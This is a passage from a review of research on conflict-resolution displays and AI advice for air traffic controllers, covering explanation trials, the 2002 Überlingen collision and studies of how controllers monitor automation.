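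Written comments from six of the 14 controllers suggest why. On the outward display, an aircraft far from the centre has little time left, but one controller wrote that people naturally think "a longer line means you have more time to react". The six called the marked solutions important and helpful, but two found the round layout hard to get used to after years with the conventional plot.

One result favours the new displays more than it should. Twelve of the 38 students tried to end a run on the conventional display without resolving the least urgent conflict, while none skipped a conflict on the new displays. Zohrevandi and colleagues attribute this to the conventional plot showing time along a straight axis. But Zohrevandi explains in a doctoral thesis that this plot showed only the next 12 minutes unless the user extended it, so the students may have skipped the conflict because it was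 not on the screen.

The team also concludes that the benefits came more from the displays than from the users' expertise. Both groups understood the conflicts better with the new displays, but expertise still mattered. With the clock display, students made more mistakes than controllers. The students also finished the tasks sooner in most conditions, but their times look better than they were because the team excluded the seven slowest students. The controllers examined the symbols longer, perhaps because they were weighing alternatives the students did not consider.

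The thesis also describes a small test, with three licensed controllers, of a display that marks complicated groups of aircraft. Without the marks, some of the controllers judged a group complex mainly because its aircraft were close together on the map, even though the altitudes or future paths made the situation simpler. All three agreed with the software's groups when they saw them. The display may have corrected a false impression left by the flat map, or the controllers may simply have accepted the software's answer.

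### Dimming the aircraft that seem irrelevant

A display can remove information instead of adding it. *Guiding Visual Attention to Relevant Flights*, a master's thesis from Delft (Kumbhar, 2024), tests a filter that starts when the controller selects a flight. Aircraft that could interact with that flight stay bright and the others fade. In one example with 16 flights, the controller has to compare the selected flight with six others instead of 15.

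The filter first finds flights whose altitudes overlap with those the selected flight will use. It then keeps any that are within 160 miles and will pass within 12 miles of the selected flight in the next 11 minutes, and any whose planned routes bring them equally close later. Kumbhar chose the limits using an earlier study in which four professional controllers picked out relevant flights in 36 versions of a traffic picture.

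Of 461 flights that the controllers judged relevant, the filter kept 417 bright and faded 44. It also kept 123 bright that the controllers had not picked. Controllers do not always agree on which flights are relevant, so the 44 omissions may not all have been dangerous. But Kumbhar used the same 36 pictures to set the filter's limits and to count its errors, so the filter would probably do worse in new traffic.

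Six lecturers and two doctoral candidates from the university then tried the filter in a simulator. None was a licensed controller, though seven of the eight had taken a five-day course in a control simulator. Each worked two 25-minute runs, one with the filter and one without, at 1.25 times normal speed. Kumbhar had built two conflicts into the traffic, and participants' own instructions could create more.

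The filter made no significant difference to safety, efficiency or workload. Participants caused 13 additional conflict alerts and four losses of separation with the filter, compared with 11 and six without it. They used a tool for checking the distance between two aircraft 28 times with the filter and 35 times without it.

The controllers still liked the filter and rated their handling of the traffic at least as good as without it. Three said the fading was so strong that flights almost disappeared. Another did not understand why the software faded some flights and not others, and was reluctant to rely on it. Several had been too busy to use it much.

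Kumbhar concludes that the filter did no harm to performance, but eight people are too few to show this, and on one measure performance was worse with the filter. Descending flights left the sector a total of 38,000 feet short of their assigned levels, spread over four participants, compared with 2,000 feet without the filter, all from one participant. Kumbhar suggests that people using the filter may have delayed descents to save fuel and then failed to complete them. They may also have struggled to judge descents, because the filter marked many aircraft when a flight had to cross several levels. A test with licensed controllers at normal speed could show whether the problem persists, and would be more useful if it also recorded whether they noticed conflicts with faded aircraft.

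### Show the limits, or recommend one solution?

Designers of solution-space displays want to show the limits and leave the choice to the controller. Others want software to find the best solution and recommend it. In the three-aircraft example, software that selects the smallest turn will recommend turning the eastbound aircraft 17 degrees to the left, which takes it in front of the northbound one. A controller might prefer to turn it 19 degrees to the right and pass behind. Kumbhar describes passing behind as a way to resolve conflicts with little workload. A solution-space display shows both options, while a recommendation to turn left would not, on its own, show that the right turn is only 2 degrees larger.

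Seeing the limits also helps people check a recommendation. Zohrevandi and colleagues cite an experiment by Borst and colleagues in which a solution space diagram made faults in automated advice easier to diagnose. That is a considerable benefit, because controllers in the 1992 advisory simulation rejected about a quarter of the suggestions they judged.

With a solution-space display, the controller still has to find a solution, and it may not be a very good one. Zou and colleagues consider these displays effective and easy to interpret, but acknowledge that they do not necessarily make traffic more efficient and often do not lead to the best solution. The travel space representation, for instance, allows only one extra waypoint, while a computer can search through routes with several turns. A recommendation also gives the controller less to read and may reduce variation between controllers.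 But if its reasons are hidden, a careful controller has to redo much of the work to check it.

The method that Zou and colleagues published in July 2026 tries to combine the two. It plans a complete route, but builds each leg from a solution space that a controller could inspect. The software removes points that would make the flight too late, require too sharp a turn or put two turns too close together. It also treats predicted conflicts as walls and removes every point hidden behind them, as seen from the aircraft's position. The remaining points are the safe places for the next turn.

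To choose among them, the software gives each point n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the flying time to the point, and h(n) is the time a direct flight from there to the exit would take. The software continues from the point with the lowest score and repeats this until it reaches the exit. A display could show each step, including the options the software rejected and the limits that ruled them out. Controllers could also restrict the number of turns.

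The fastest version found a route in an average of 3.2 milliseconds on a grid with 2.5-mile spacing in a Dutch sector. A controller could therefore try different clearances without a noticeable wait. Another version finds a conflict-free route more often because it searches more possibilities, but it is about 27 times slower on average.

Zou and colleagues did not test the method with controllers. They distinguish between an algorithm whose steps people can trace and one that people understand, and their results show only that the method's steps are traceable. Showing a search with hundreds of rejected points could also clutter the display, as already happens with solution-space displays in dense traffic.

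The method also uses a simplified version of the controller's job. It plans at one flight level and a constant speed, and it assumes that aircraft turn instantly and that the software has every other aircraft's route. Controllers can add a margin to the separation minimum to cover some of the uncertainty. The software leaves the routes of flights already in the sector unchanged and looks for a route around them for each new arrival. A controller might instead solve the conflict by turning one of the earlier flights or changing its level, but the recommended route would not show either option.

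## Do explanations of an AI's advice help controllers?

Suppose the controller in the three-aircraft example would turn the eastbound aircraft 19 degrees right, but the software recommends 17 degrees left. The controller has to work out whether the recommended turn is better or the software has missed something, and an explanation might help. Researchers have tested several kinds of explanation, but only in simulations, and mostly with one conflict at a time.

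### Matching advice and visible reasons

MAHALO, a European research project that ended in 2022, distinguished two properties of advice. Strategic conformance is how closely the solution a system proposes matches the one the controller would have chosen. Transparency is how much the system shows of what it is doing and why. Either can be high while the other is low, and Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) give each combination a nickname in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*.

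| | Reasons hidden | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| Advice differs from the controller's solution | "Stupid AI" | "Peculiar AI" |
| Advice matches the controller's solution | "Confusing AI" | "Perfect AI" |

If the AI advised this controller to turn an aircraft 19 degrees right and the screen showed nothing else, the advice would be "Confusing AI", which the project describes as "It's doing the right thing, but I don't understand why". If the AI advised a turn of 17 degrees left and a diagram showed that the third aircraft rules out the smaller right turns, the advice would be "Peculiar AI".

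The nicknames imply that the controller's own solution is the right one. That is reasonable when several solutions are safe and the choice is a matter of style. But controllers can be wrong, and software that has learned from them may repeat their mistake, giving them no reason to recheck their solution.

### Advice modelled on each controller

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes MAHALO's trials with licensed controllers in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 short conflicts without help. There were six different conflicts, each shown six times with the map rotated so that nobody would recognise the repeats. In each conflict, two aircraft at the same level were on course to meet.

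The team drew a solution space diagram of each conflict and trained a neural network to link the image to which aircraft the controller turned and by how much, such as 11 to 15 degrees for aircraft A. Thirty-six examples per person were too few for a stable model, so the researchers built the personal models by hand, looking for patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict.

Machine learning did produce the other two models. The group model learned from all the controllers' solutions, 720 for the Italian trial and 1,296 for the Swedish one. The optimised model learned by trial and error, without any controllers' solutions, to avoid losses of separation while keeping aircraft close to their planned routes.

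Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to two of the conflicts, one with courses 68 degrees apart and one with courses 134 degrees apart. Software now handled the routine clearances and proposed a turn from one of the three models. It showed the proposal as a plain line, as a line on a solution space diagram, or as a line on the diagram with a short text giving the target separation. Each controller worked 18 runs, one for each combination of conflict, model and display. They could accept or change the proposal, and in Sweden they could also reject it and turn the other aircraft instead.

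Linköping University, a partner in the project, reports 36 controllers. Westin and colleagues report 34 but analysed 32 (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden) because the data from two were faulty. The 1,296 training solutions match 36 controllers solving 36 conflicts each, so two controllers may have dropped out between the phases.

### Which advice did the controllers accept?

| Trial and conflict | What controllers usually did | Agreement ratings |
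|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Accepted optimised advice as given; slightly changed personal and group advice | Optimised above personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No significant difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Accepted personal advice as given; often changed optimised and group advice | Personal and optimised above group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Accepted personal and group advice as given; often changed optimised advice | Personal and group above optimised |

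Personal advice, modelled on each controller's own solutions, did well in Sweden but not in Italy. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer than the personal advice to what they would have done. They changed the separation that the optimised advice aimed for by an average of 0.5 miles, compared with 1.6 miles for the personal advice. The weak personal models probably explain this. Each was based on six solutions, and most controllers had varied the aircraft, the direction of the turn or the separation from one attempt to the next.

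The "optimised" version also differed between the two countries. The Italian version aimed for a separation of about 7 miles and gave its advice 20 seconds into the run. The Swedish version aimed for about 10.5 miles, more than twice the separation minimum, and gave its advice more than a minute and a half into the run.

Because of these differences, the team compared controllers by the separation they had kept in the first phase. Those whose habits were closer to the optimised advice generally responded to it more favourably. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict with the fullest explanation, for example, these controllers changed the separation by a median of 1.1 miles, compared with 3.2 miles for the others. This is better evidence for the value of matching advice to controllers' habits than the comparison between models, but the team chose the grouping after seeing the data and each group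 had only seven to nine people.

Workload ratings differed overall between the models in only one of the four comparisons, the Italian 134-degree conflict. In that conflict, ratings rose as the advice became less personal, but no two models differed significantly. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice.

Adding explanations had no significant overall effect on any measure. Westin and colleagues had expected explanations to make controllers more favourable to the advice, but the results tended in the opposite direction. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with group advice rose as the display showed more, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. The researchers suggest that showing controllers the intended separation also lets them see that it is not the one they would have chosen.

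CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Union's summary of the MAHALO project, argues that lower acceptance may mean an explanation has worked. If software gave poor advice, a good explanation should make controllers accept less of it. To judge an explanation, researchers therefore need to know whether people accept the good advice and refuse the bad. MAHALO could not measure this because none of its three models was designed to give bad advice.

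Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that the greatest benefits come from advice that matches the controller's own solution and comes with little explanation, the "Confusing AI" of the table, and that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. The trials support the narrower conclusion that controllers who already have a solution in mind need little explanation of matching advice, because they can compare it with their own. But they also gain little from such advice beyond confirmation. Software is most useful when it finds a better solution than the controller would have, and then the controller needs a reason to prefer it. The project's guidelines recommend that software look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where that is sensible, and explain itself when it goes against them.

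Controllers still have to read matching advice. CORDIS points out that a controller without an adviser only has to find a solution, while one with an adviser must also process the advice and compare it with their own plan. The form of the advice can also influence the plan. MAHALO's software always proposed turning one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly.

### Liking an explanation and acting on it

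MAHALO grew out of an earlier project, MUFASA, in which 16 controllers were shown replays of their own solutions disguised as a computer's advice. The controllers accepted these replays more often and more quickly than other advice, but still rejected a quarter of them. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tried to find out why people would reject their own solutions.

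In one study, 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, worked on a conflict between two aircraft crossing at right angles. Each controller solved it four times without help. Two weeks later, they received advice that followed either their own style or a colleague's.

The trainees saw the advice on two versions of the solution space diagram. One was a ring that marked the blocked headings at the aircraft's present speed. The other showed the blocked headings at every speed at once. Both gave access to the same information, but with the ring a trainee had to scroll through the speeds and remember which headings were blocked at each.

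In the questionnaires, the trainees clearly preferred the full diagram. They found it more cluttered, but thought it made the reasons for a solution much easier to understand and gave a better overview of the alternatives. In the simulation, they accepted the same share of advice with both displays. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that matched a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

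The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals. The researchers told them some came from another controller and some from automation. The stated source did not affect what they accepted, but in the questionnaires they rated the "human" solutions as safer and closer to their own, although the solutions were identical. Two respondents said they had accepted advice they did not agree with. All participants knew that every proposal would solve the conflict, which gave them little reason to refuse one.

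The questionnaires and the simulation may have given different results because nine trainees were too few to reveal a moderate effect. Another explanation, which Westin, Borst and Hilburn raise, is that the full diagram showed the traffic more clearly but did not show why the software had chosen one solution over another. People can find such a display helpful and still have no new reason to accept the advice.

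Questionnaires can also be a poor guide to what controllers do. Seven of the 14 had consistently solved the conflict by having one particular aircraft pass behind the other. When the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve it, none described that solution, and four described the reverse. A model based on controllers' stated preferences could therefore differ from one based on their clearances.

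### Three ways to present a computer's search

ARTIMATION, another European project, tried to show how software had searched for its advice. The software used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate solutions, each a set of flight paths for the aircraft in the conflict. It scores each candidate on how long any conflict lasts, how long the paths are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best candidates, combines and alters them to make new ones, and repeats the process.

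*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) describes three displays of the algorithm's result. The "black box" display showed only the chosen solution, with its turning points numbered in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. Even this display gave controllers more than their usual tools, which flag a conflict but don't solve it.

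The heat map added other paths that the algorithm had tried. The software blurred each path slightly and overlaid them all, so that similar paths merged into coloured areas. The areas were green where the paths kept the aircraft more than 7 miles apart and red where they did not. The point where green changed to red showed how long the controller could wait before turning an aircraft.

The storyboard showed each step of the solution as a picture. It could also include a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which showed what the controller would have to do if they did not act right away.

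The full study in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) took place at France's civil aviation school in Toulouse, with 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students about to leave for their first control centres. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds and then drew the solution they would use. All 11 experts preferred the black box display, as did six students. Three students preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard.

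The experts preferred the black box mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide sooner. One said that "ATCOs [air traffic controllers] have one second to understand the proposal by a tool". They also found it hard to tell which coloured area on the heat map belonged to which aircraft, and objected to using red for anything that did not need immediate action. Students who liked the heat map said it let them work out their own solution.

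Early results from nine of the experts suggest that the explanations did not achieve their main purpose of helping users understand the AI's advice. The experts rated their agreement with the statement "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" on a scale from 1 to 5. For easy conflicts, the average was 4.3 with both the black box and the heat map, and 4.2 with the storyboard. For hard conflicts, it was 3.4 with all three. The heat map scored slightly higher than the black box for trust (3.2 against 2.9), but nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion about that difference.

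Most participants thought the algorithm's solutions were good, but said that seeing a solution different from their own made them think twice. Students mentioned this more often. The experts tended to assume their own solution was best until the software proved otherwise, while the students gave both solutions equal weight. Doubt can be useful if the software is right, but it takes time either way. The study did not record whether people who changed their minds ended up with better solutions.

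### Brain activity and the heat map

The participants also wore headsets that recorded their brains' electrical activity. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025, *Brain Informatics*) uses such recordings to compare the heat map with the black box. Its 11 experts and 10 students match those of the full study in age, sex and background, so they are almost certainly the same people.

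The researchers estimated mental workload from two kinds of brain wave. Theta waves at the front of the head grow stronger with effort, and alpha waves further back grow weaker, so the ratio of theta to alpha rises with workload. This ratio was significantly lower with the heat map for both experts and students. The choice of display accounted for about a fifth of the variation within individuals, but less than 2% of the total variation, because people differed greatly from one another.

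Cartocci and colleagues take this as evidence that the heat map made the advice easier to process. It may have, but participants could also have shown less effort because they examined the advice less carefully. Accuracy and decision time would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper analyses neither. Participants also had only one conflict to consider, whereas a controller in a busy sector has to keep track of other aircraft while reading a heat map.

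The questionnaire results are harder to accept. Cartocci and colleagues report that people were more willing to use the heat map than the black box, but the full study, using the same two questions, found the black box significantly more acceptable. The two analyses may have drawn on different runs, but they can't both be right about what these 21 people wanted. In the interviews, the experts again favoured the black box, which is consistent with the full study.

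Both papers find that students were more willing than experts to use the tools, whichever display they saw. The students were also about 20 years younger, so their greater willingness could be due to their age, their inexperience or both.

### Watching Hawk and Falcon

In 2026, Project Bluebird reported on sessions in which controllers watched software direct a whole simulated sector. The project compared two agents, programs that issue clearances on their own. Hawk follows rules and does not plan beyond its next clearance. Falcon calculates efficient plans for a group of aircraft together.

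Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, chose to show two kinds of information that controllers already use in their own reasoning. The display marked the relevant aircraft, those that limit what the agent can safely do with the selected flight. It also drew the planned paths for Falcon, but controllers had to infer any plan of Hawk's from a scrolling list of its clearances. The controllers said what they were thinking as they watched.

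The marks helped the controllers find mistakes and see their causes. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers noticed that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one mile every five minutes. One of them called the difference "basically nothing". They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft following one another. Without the mark, they would have seen only an unnecessary clearance and had to guess the reason.

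The controllers could not work out from the display why Hawk kept one flight on an assigned heading when they thought the flight could have returned to its own route. Falcon was generally harder to follow. The controllers valued its complete plans, but one said "it is a lot to interpret", because the display also showed Falcon's plans for all the other flights.

Seeing an agent's reasons did not by itself make the controllers trust it. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. An agent could keep aircraft safely apart, for reasons the controllers understood, and still not meet their standards. Some controllers became more negative as they saw a mistake repeated.

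These findings are preliminary and qualitative. Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part or how many mistakes the controllers missed, and they did not compare these sessions with sessions without the marks. The controllers were also watching and had no traffic of their own to handle. The sessions show that people can use this kind of display to diagnose mistakes, but not how often they would do so at work.

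An earlier study of British controllers suggests why recognising a tool's faults may matter more than trusting it in general. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, found that the tools controllers use today are not dependable in all circumstances, but the work is safe because controllers know where each tool fails and how to work around it. If controllers learned from an explanation where an AI adviser fails, the explanation could be valuable even if it lowered their opinion of the adviser.

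### Is more explanation better?

Experts in Toulouse said the time it takes to read explanations was a main reason they preferred the black box. However, MAHALO timed responses and found no significant effect of adding explanation. In the 2015 study, trainees took a median of 10.2 seconds to answer advice in a colleague's style with the ring and 13.3 seconds with the full diagram, but response times did not differ significantly overall. ARTIMATION required everyone to look at each display for at least 30 seconds, so it could not show how quickly a controller can use one.

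Three extra seconds would matter little several minutes before a conflict, but more after a conflict alert, when an average response already takes 29 of the 50 to 90 seconds available. Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that in urgent situations controllers may need no explanation beyond the separation the advice aims for, and that they should decide what else to see and when. The Toulouse participants also wanted the tools on demand, and thought fuller explanations would be more useful in training and planning.

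A persuasive reason can also support wrong advice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn cite research from other fields in which well-designed explanations gained people's trust but hid the automation's errors. No trial in this section tested this by giving controllers wrong advice both with and without a convincing reason. It could happen in air traffic control, given the experienced controllers who accepted advice they disagreed with, but those controllers had been assured that the advice was safe.

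Some kinds of explanation probably help more than others. A solution space diagram can show a controller what is wrong with a suggested turn, because a bad turn points into a red area, whereas a sentence that gives only the reasons in favour of the turn cannot. In the experiment by Borst and colleagues mentioned earlier, the diagram made faulty advice easier to diagnose. But a diagram cannot expose an error in the data it shares with the advice. If the software has the wrong cleared level for a third aircraft, both the diagram and the advice may leave that aircraft out.

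Finally, an explanation may not describe the computation that produced the advice. Cartocci and colleagues distinguish systems whose workings people can inspect directly from those that need a separate explanation afterwards. MAHALO's diagram was based on the geometry of the traffic, so apart from the line marking the proposed turn, it would have looked the same whichever model had given the advice. ARTIMATION's heat map used paths that the algorithm had tried, but left out those the designers considered less relevant. It also omitted the scores, so a controller could not see why one green path had scored higher than another. None of these trials measured whether such gaps mislead controllers.

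With Project Bluebird's Mallard agent, by contrast, the explanation is a record of the steps the software took. Kent, De Ath and colleagues designed it for airspace where aircraft follow fixed, parallel routes (*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, 2026). Mallard classifies each conflict, takes the first suitable manoeuvre from a ranked list and simulates the whole sector to check that it is safe. If it isn't, Mallard tries the next. It stops at the first complete plan that works, so it may choose a descent because the option above it on the list failed, rather than because the descent was the best choice.

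Kent and colleagues built a detailed display for training and review that lets controllers replay each conflict and see which manoeuvre Mallard chose and how it changed the plan. They propose a much simpler display for live work, which would show the planned paths, the clearances ready to issue and any conflict alerts with suggested solutions, with the details available on request. British controllers who went through example conflicts with the team found Mallard's reasoning broadly familiar, but the team has not yet tested either display with controllers.

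## How does it become unclear what the system is doing and who should act?

Even a good explanation does little to help a controller who does not realise that part of the system has stopped working, or who thinks someone else is dealing with the conflict. A situation is unclear here when the controller cannot tell what information the system has, what it is doing, whether it is working, or who should act.

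This can happen in four ways. A function may stop without the controller realising. The system may work from data that no longer match the traffic. Two systems or people may give contradictory instructions. A controller who has only been monitoring may suddenly have to take over. The most detailed evidence comes from the investigation of a 2002 collision, which involved older, rule-based equipment. The evidence on monitoring comes from a simulation, and the analysis of AI advice below concerns a hypothetical system.

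### What technicians switched off in Zurich

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Germany had delegated the airspace to the Zurich control centre. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what happened in the control room and both cockpits.

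The centre was rearranging its upper sectors that night, which required work on several computer systems. Two controllers were on duty, but one went to rest in a lounge at about 21:15 (all times are UTC, two hours behind local time). This broke no written rule for the night shift, and managers had tolerated it for years. The other controller stayed with one assistant, who was not qualified to direct traffic.

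The table shows the state of the equipment and what he knew about it.

| Function | State that night | What the controller knew |
|---|---|---|
| Visual conflict alert | Off from about 21:18 | He did not realise it was off, and nothing on the screen showed this. |
| Audible conflict alert | Working | Nobody in the room heard it when it sounded. |
| Automatic matching of radar symbols to flight plans | Off from about 21:18 | He noticed a missing call sign and tried to match it by hand. |
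| Separation minimum | 7 miles instead of 5 | He remembered the change. |
| Direct telephone lines | Off from 21:23 to 21:34:37 | He had agreed to the shutdown, but nobody told him when the lines worked again. |
| Backup telephone | Faulty | He found out when his calls failed. |

The visual alert should have appeared 120 seconds before the aircraft came within 6.5 miles of each other. They were closing at about 12 miles a minute, so they reached that distance about 32 seconds before the collision. The alert would therefore have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and almost two minutes before the controller acted. The BFU believes this would have given him ample time to keep the aircraft apart.

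A memorandum had announced that controllers would be working in a "fallback mode" but did not state that this mode had no visual alert. Neither controller had read the written instructions, but reading them would have made little difference because they did not explain how the work would affect the equipment. The outgoing supervisor mentioned the work only in general terms, and the system manager did not explain which functions the controllers would lose. A second system manager and a technical expert were in the room and could have helped, but the controller took them for ordinary technicians.

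The report is not entirely consistent about the alert. According to its findings, the controller was unaware that the alert was off, but according to its summary, he remembered this only later. In either case, he did not allow for the missing alert when it mattered.

The BFU does not list the missing alert as a cause of the accident. It considers the fallback mode good enough for safe work, because controllers must be able to separate aircraft without an alert. But the centre had removed several protections at once, and nobody had assessed the combined risk or arranged for a second controller to stay.

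### Flight data that no longer matched the traffic

The centre printed a paper strip for each flight, showing its planned route, times and levels. The two strips showed no point where the flights would cross. Both aircraft had since received permission to fly directly to a radio beacon, so their paths differed from the printed routes. The controller could have found the conflict only by comparing the strips with the radar picture.

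At 21:30:11, the Tupolev's crew called in at 36,000 feet. The Boeing had reached the same level 21 seconds earlier, and its crew did not have to report this. The aircraft were still about 64 miles apart, and a routine instruction to the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet would have resolved the conflict.

By then a delayed Airbus needed the controller's help to land at Friedrichshafen. It was on a different radio frequency, so he had to roll his chair to a second workstation, where the map had a different scale. He also tried to phone the airport seven times. The other controller was resting, so nobody was comparing the strips with the radar.

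Modern planning software can have the same problem. If a controller sends an aircraft on a direct route but does not enter the change, a conflict probe may keep checking the old route. It will then show no conflict, which looks the same as a correct prediction that the new route is safe.

### Two instructions in opposite directions

The neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe did get a conflict alert. Its controllers tried eleven times to call Zurich, but heard first a busy signal and then a ringing tone. Zurich had not told its neighbours about the work. Under the rules, Karlsruhe's controllers had to coordinate with Zurich before intervening, so they had no authority to act on the alert without getting through.

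| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 seconds | The conflict alert activates in Karlsruhe. |
| 103 seconds | This is the last moment when an instruction to descend at a normal rate could preserve separation. |
| 50 seconds | Collision avoidance equipment warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 seconds | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
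| 36 seconds | The equipment tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilots are already starting down. |
| 32 seconds | The audible alert sounds once in Zurich, but nobody hears it. |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear the message. |
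| 8 seconds | The Zurich radar picture updates and clearly shows the Boeing's descent. |
| 0 seconds | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The collision avoidance equipment on the two aircraft had coordinated its instructions so that one would climb and the other descend. The controller took no part in this exchange and received no automatic notice of it. He had already decided to send the Tupolev down when the equipment issued its instruction to climb, so he was not overruling that instruction.

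In the Tupolev, the copilot said the equipment was telling them to climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller's second instruction seemed to confirm the decision to descend. The crew's manual was ambiguous because it described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against the equipment's instructions. International rules were ambiguous as well.

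EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed the equipment. The BFU also believes that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if the equipment had not reacted. The danger arose because one crew followed the equipment and the other followed the controller, which sent both aircraft down.

When the controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus. The radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. Twenty seconds before the collision, it showed the Boeing just 100 feet below its assigned level, within the normal tolerance. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the equipment's instruction, because the copilot was away from his seat at first and the frequency was then busy. A call from the Airbus on the other frequency overlapped with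 their report.

The direct telephone lines also started working again 55 seconds before the collision. Four calls then went unanswered, three of them from Karlsruhe. The BFU thinks the controller very probably ignored the ringing because nobody had told him that the telephones were working again.

### What changed after Überlingen

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, require pilots to follow their collision avoidance equipment even when a controller tells them otherwise. Pilots must now do this. The BFU also asked ICAO to develop a way to send the equipment's instructions to the ground automatically, so that controllers would know when pilots were following them.

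The report also recommended having at least two controllers on active duty in Zurich at all times, with another for approaches to Friedrichshafen. It recommended that workstations show when the conflict alert was unavailable and that the audible alert continue until the controller acknowledged it. It also recommended a telephone system that would automatically redirect calls if the main lines failed. The report does not show how many of these recommendations the authorities carried out.

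By the time the report appeared, training for new controllers had begun to cover stress, human error and when to ask for help, none of which the Zurich controller had studied. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide, which ran the centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

The recommendation most relevant to newer software is to show when an alert is unavailable. The screen shows no warning both when the alert is off and when it has found no conflict. The display has to make the difference visible without the controller looking for it, because a controller who believes the alert is working has no reason to check.

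### Monitoring instead of controlling

Under "free flight", pilots would have kept their own aircraft separated, while controllers would mostly have watched and intervened only if necessary. In a 2001 paper, Metzger and Parasuraman tested how this would affect controllers' ability to find conflicts. The results below come from *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a set of unsigned notes on that paper.

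According to the notes, 14 certified controllers took part, though the paper's abstract gives the number as 18. Each worked with moderate traffic (about 11 aircraft) and heavy traffic (about 17), both as an active controller and as a monitor. Active controllers found conflicts and issued clearances to solve them, while monitors only clicked a button when they saw a conflict. The researchers used the same traffic patterns in both roles so that differences in the conflicts would not affect the comparison, but they rotated the map and changed the call signs.

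Controllers detected conflicts an average of 251 seconds in advance when actively controlling traffic and 197 seconds in advance when monitoring it. Monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes in heavy traffic but not in moderate traffic.

Monitoring delayed detection but did not significantly change how many potential conflicts people missed. They missed significantly more in heavy traffic (65%) than in moderate traffic (15%).

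An average of 197 seconds is still enough to solve most conflicts. In the worked encounter, a slow response needed about 89 seconds of warning. A two-minute delay matters more for conflicts that people detect late even when they are in control, because it could use up all the remaining time.

Heavy traffic raised controllers' workload, but whether they were actively controlling or only monitoring had no significant effect on it. The researchers suggest that active controllers spent less effort on watching but more on solving conflicts. Controllers remembered few of the aircraft's altitudes in either role, about 17% when controlling and 6% when monitoring. This difference was only marginally significant.

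These results may not apply to AI. The controllers were monitoring pilots, not software, and were unused to airspace without fixed routes. Metzger and Parasuraman consider the two kinds of monitoring equivalent because both take decisions away from the controller, but they did not test this. People who have to solve a conflict also have more reason to report it early than people who only click a button, so part of the delay may be due to the task the controllers were given.

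The 2001 experiment varied whether controllers were in charge. No one seems to have directly replicated it with AI that issues clearances. The same researchers later ran a related experiment with an imperfect conflict-detection aid, but it varied the help that controllers received.

### Software that checks other software

If people are slow to notice that an automated tool is wrong, another program could check it for them. The European project AISA built a prototype to do this. According to CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, the prototype combines aviation data in a knowledge graph, which stores facts about things and the relationships between them. It then draws conclusions from these facts and compares those conclusions with other tools' output.

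In the earlier example, the system gave a false alert for an aircraft levelling off at 34,000 feet beneath another at 35,000. A knowledge graph could record that the first aircraft is cleared only to 34,000 feet and that the second is staying at 35,000. From these facts, the software could conclude that the predicted conflict will not happen if both crews follow their clearances.

The team tested the prototype in simulations with controllers. Tomislav Radisic, the project coordinator, said it worked as expected and reacted to some incorrect outputs that the controllers had missed. CORDIS does not report how many controllers took part, how many errors the software caught, or how often it flagged a correct output as wrong. The result therefore shows that the idea can work, but not how reliable the prototype is.

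The controllers were less pleased with how the software delivered the information. They generally disliked its recorded messages because they expect only pilots to talk to them, and some thought the messages came too early. The AISA team planned to look at visual messages instead. In the Irish experiment described earlier, a spoken "conflict" helped controllers find the right aircraft faster, but that was a single word about an urgent problem.

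A checking program can also share the mistakes of the tool it checks. If a controller forgets to enter a new cleared level, both programs may use the old one and agree on a wrong answer. When they disagree, the controller has to decide between them. A display that showed which fact they disagreed about, such as the cleared level, would let the controller check it with the pilot.

### One recommendation, from the screen to the decision

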